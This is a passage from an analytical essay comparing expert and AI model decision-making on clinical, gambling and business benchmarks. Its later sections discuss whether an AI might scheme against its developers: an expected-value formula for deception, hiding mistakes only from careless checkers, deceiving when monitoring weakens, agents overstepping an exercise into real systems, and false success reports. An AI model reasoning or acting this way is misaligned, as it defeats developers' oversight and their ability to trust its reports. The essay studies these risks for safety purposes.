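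Five doctors averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. The models were also overconfident, often giving the same wrong answer when the researchers repeated a question. However, on 20 of the questions most of the doctors were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those. The scores are a poor guide to current systems because the questions are deliberately strange and newer models have replaced all the ones in the study.

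*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 5,383 pairs of cases. The first case in each pair is a typical example of a disease. The second is almost the same, but the findings that distinguish the disease from a similar one point to the other disease.

| Model | Diagnosed the first case correctly | Diagnosed both correctly | Kept the first diagnosis for the second case, after getting the first right |
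|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% |

So the weakness was still there in models a generation newer than o1, but the test has limits. A language model wrote the altered cases, although four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% of them sound. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how many would have made the same mistake.

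GPT-5 missed the changed finding in about 35% of its errors. In others, it noticed the finding but gave it too little thought, or reasoned its way back to the first diagnosis. Klein's collection of poor human decisions contained a similar mix of errors.

Two studies from the summer of 2026 cover later models or broader clinical reasoning. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) scored 16 models on questions about patient records. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 on items labelled "yes" and 0.67 on ambiguous ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.77 and 0.33. The strongest models may therefore handle unclear evidence much better than weaker ones, even if they are about equal when the evidence is clear. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), three leading models met 28.5% to 42.3% of the experts' criteria for reasoning, but 87.5% of those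 for following instructions. Neither set of scores shows how doctors would have done.

### Gambling tasks and business decisions

Models have done much better on simple gambles. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychological tests. In the first, players had to learn by trial and error which decks of cards paid best in the long run, and all five models beat the human average. In another, the rules changed without warning, and models often did better than people.

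The remaining test measured risk-taking. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people typically staked about 25% of their points, and they staked more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever the odds.

Li and colleagues describe the models' betting as more rigid than people's, but it was also closer to the betting that maximizes expected value. If a correct bet wins as much as a wrong one loses, each point staked with a 60% chance of winning gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the best stake is always the largest allowed. But Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked under 30% and scored worse than the people.

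These models are also out of date, but they already scored close to the best possible, so newer ones have little room to improve. However, the tests are very different from an emergency, because players knew their options, received quick feedback and could try again.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 business decision problems, which 47 professionals wrote based on cases they had worked on. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of them. Human experts solved 92.4% of a sample of 33 problems.

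This gap probably overstates the experts' advantage. The same people wrote the problems, the checklists used for marking and the human answers. They also had to keep rewriting the problems until a weaker model failed a large part of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The study still shows that judging a detailed situation is much harder for models than choosing between two colours.

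### The argument from human experts

Human experts learn from feedback on familiar cases. When a case is new, many of them extend an old pattern to it, because reasoning it through requires time, doubt and often help from other people. Developers also train AI systems through feedback, so the human cases in earlier sections suggest that an AI system in a new situation may act from learned habits rather than calculate expected value.

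The fire officers' reliance on recognition fits the claim that experts learn from feedback. But experts also learn why their methods work, and that knowledge can help them with a new problem. It apparently helped the pilots who practised with varied failures.

Many experts extend old patterns to new situations, but far from all do. More of Rudolph's trainee anaesthetists jumped between diagnoses than fixated on one. Fuller reasoning isn't always better, as the case of the airline planners in the snowstorm suggests.

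AI training is less like people's training than it sounds. Developers often reward models for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and models learn to write out long chains of reasoning because this produces more correct answers. Calculating can therefore be a learned habit too. A model with this habit may set out options and probabilities in a situation that is new to it, as an analyst might after years of doing so at work.

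The conclusion is therefore plausible for tasks like the clinical tests, where models repeated a familiar diagnosis, but not for tasks like the gambles, where several models came close to the best strategy. These direct tests are better evidence than the analogy with experts, which is useful mainly for suggesting what to test, such as whether a model that does well on ordinary cases notices when one is different.

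### Differences between models and people

The wording of a threat can change what a language model does, even though the model has no startle reflex and no stress hormones to push it towards habit. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. That may be a reasonable response to a graver situation, or a pattern learned from what people have written about such situations.

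A model can also write several pages of reasoning in the time a pilot needs to read a checklist, but the extra time does not help much if the model uses it to justify its first idea. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 both reason at length before they answer, and both did worse than the doctors.

The type of reasoning seems to matter more. Chen, Zhu and colleagues built a system that made a small model, Qwen3-32B, look for evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, including expected evidence that was missing. The share of altered cases in which the model kept the familiar diagnosis fell modestly, from 43% to 38%, and to 34% when it could also draw on stored experience from earlier cases. Cohen and colleagues proposed training people to criticise their first impressions in a similar way.

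People often need someone else to correct their diagnosis. A developer can have copies of a model check one another, but the copies have the same training and may make the same mistakes because of it, as the operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island did. In the *MedEinst* tests, having several copies of Qwen3-32B debate a case reduced the rate of familiar mistakes only from 43% to 40%, and accuracy on typical cases fell from 40% to 30%.

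Models also train on far more varied material than any person could read, including accident reports, medical textbooks and histories of wars, so fewer situations should be entirely new to them. However, reading about a situation doesn't provide feedback on it, and classroom training made no clear difference in the Kosovo experiment.

A model may also mistake a real crisis for a test, the reverse of the 1979 false alarm, because so much of its training consists of exercises. It might then take risks it would otherwise avoid. In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which autonomous agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) went beyond an exercise and interfered with real computer systems. An agent's actions alone cannot show whether it mistook those systems for part of the exercise.

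The same uncertainty affects the research. Payne's models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they treated the simulated crisis as a game. It is unclear whether they would be more careful in a real crisis or treat it as a game too.

A model's written reasoning does not settle the question, because it may not show what drives the action. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on a new question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, and newer models' explanations may be more accurate. People's explanations can also miss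 what drives their actions, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977, but researchers can at least rerun a model with one fact changed and see whether its answer changes.

### Whether a model would calculate before deceiving its developers

The difference between habit and calculation matters for the worry that an advanced AI might behave well during training in order to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Such a model would be misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend, and it would have to hide this.

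Deceiving the developers would be a gamble. Suppose that, in terms of the model's own aims, successful deception is worth *S*, getting caught is worth *C* and honest cooperation is worth *H*. If *p* is the chance of success, a model that maximised expected value would deceive when:

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *C* > *H*

If *S* is 100, *C* is 0 and *H* is 40, deceiving its developers has the higher expected payoff for the model only if *p*, the chance of success, is above 40%. Better monitoring would lower *p*, and developers could also raise *H* by offering the model better outcomes when it cooperates. As in Petrov's case, the decision depends on numbers that are hard to estimate.

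A model might behave as if it had done this calculation without ever doing it. Suppose it sometimes hides a mistake during training. A careless checker misses the mistake and rewards the model, while a careful one finds it and marks the model down. Over thousands of tasks, the model could learn to hide mistakes only from careless checkers. Its habits would follow the odds of getting caught, much as a strong chess player's first idea tends to be a good move. More varied training could make its habits match those odds more closely.

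A capable model could also stop and actually calculate. Deceiving its developers on a large scale would be an unusual, high-stakes decision, and a person with plenty of time might list the options before making such a decision. Models already reason this way about other problems, and several handled gambles well in the tests by Li and colleagues.

However, habits that work for small deceptions may not work for a large one. Hiding a mistake is common and gets quick feedback, but a model would have little or no experience of trying to take control from its developers. Neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition would clearly hold there. The model might extend a habit of honesty or its habit of hiding mistakes, depending on which of its training tasks the situation resembled.

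Scheming would also require a model to keep up the deception consistently across many separate tasks, yet the models that Jensen and colleagues tested often did not give the same advice five times in a row. Carlsmith allows that a model may pursue its goals in a "messy" way, through a mixture of tendencies, and such a model seems less likely to carry out a long and careful plan. But newer models may be more consistent, and a model that gives inconsistent advice can still be consistent about other things.

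Habits probably lead to much the same choices as explicit calculation when deceptions are small and frequent. This is less likely for a single large deception. These claims are inferences from how people and models learn, because none of the studies described here tested a model that was trying to deceive its developers. A model that acts from habit in most of its work could still reason carefully about one decision.

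### Why neither possibility guarantees safe behaviour

If a model decides whether to deceive developers by weighing its chance of success, they could deter it by making deception likely to fail, but only for as long as that remained true. The model might cooperate for years and then deceive them when the monitoring weakened. It could also overestimate its chance of success and attempt a deception that a better-informed model would not, and developers would have to deal with the attempt even if it failed.

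The best argument for training good habits is that a model acting from them might never consider deceiving anyone, which would be safer than relying on deterrence. But those habits can fail in situations unlike the ones where the model learned them, as the Air France pilots' airspeed training did.

Bad habits can also lead a model to cause harm without benefiting from it. A model that had learned to report success whatever happened might tell power station staff that a valve was closed when it was open. Because the false report would not be part of a plan, a threat of punishment might not prevent it.

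Even a very good habit may not be reliable enough. A model that behaves badly in one decision out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times in a million decisions, and any one of those could be serious.

Researchers could test whether a model deceives out of calculation or habit by changing the odds of detection while keeping the rest of the situation the same. If the model deceived them more often when it was less likely to get caught, even in settings unlike its training, that would suggest calculation or a habit that closely resembles it. If its behaviour depended on whether the task looked familiar, habit would be the better explanation. Researchers can rerun a situation with a model, which nobody can do with the night of Petrov's false alarm, but they would have to make it realistic enough that the model did not recognise it as a test.
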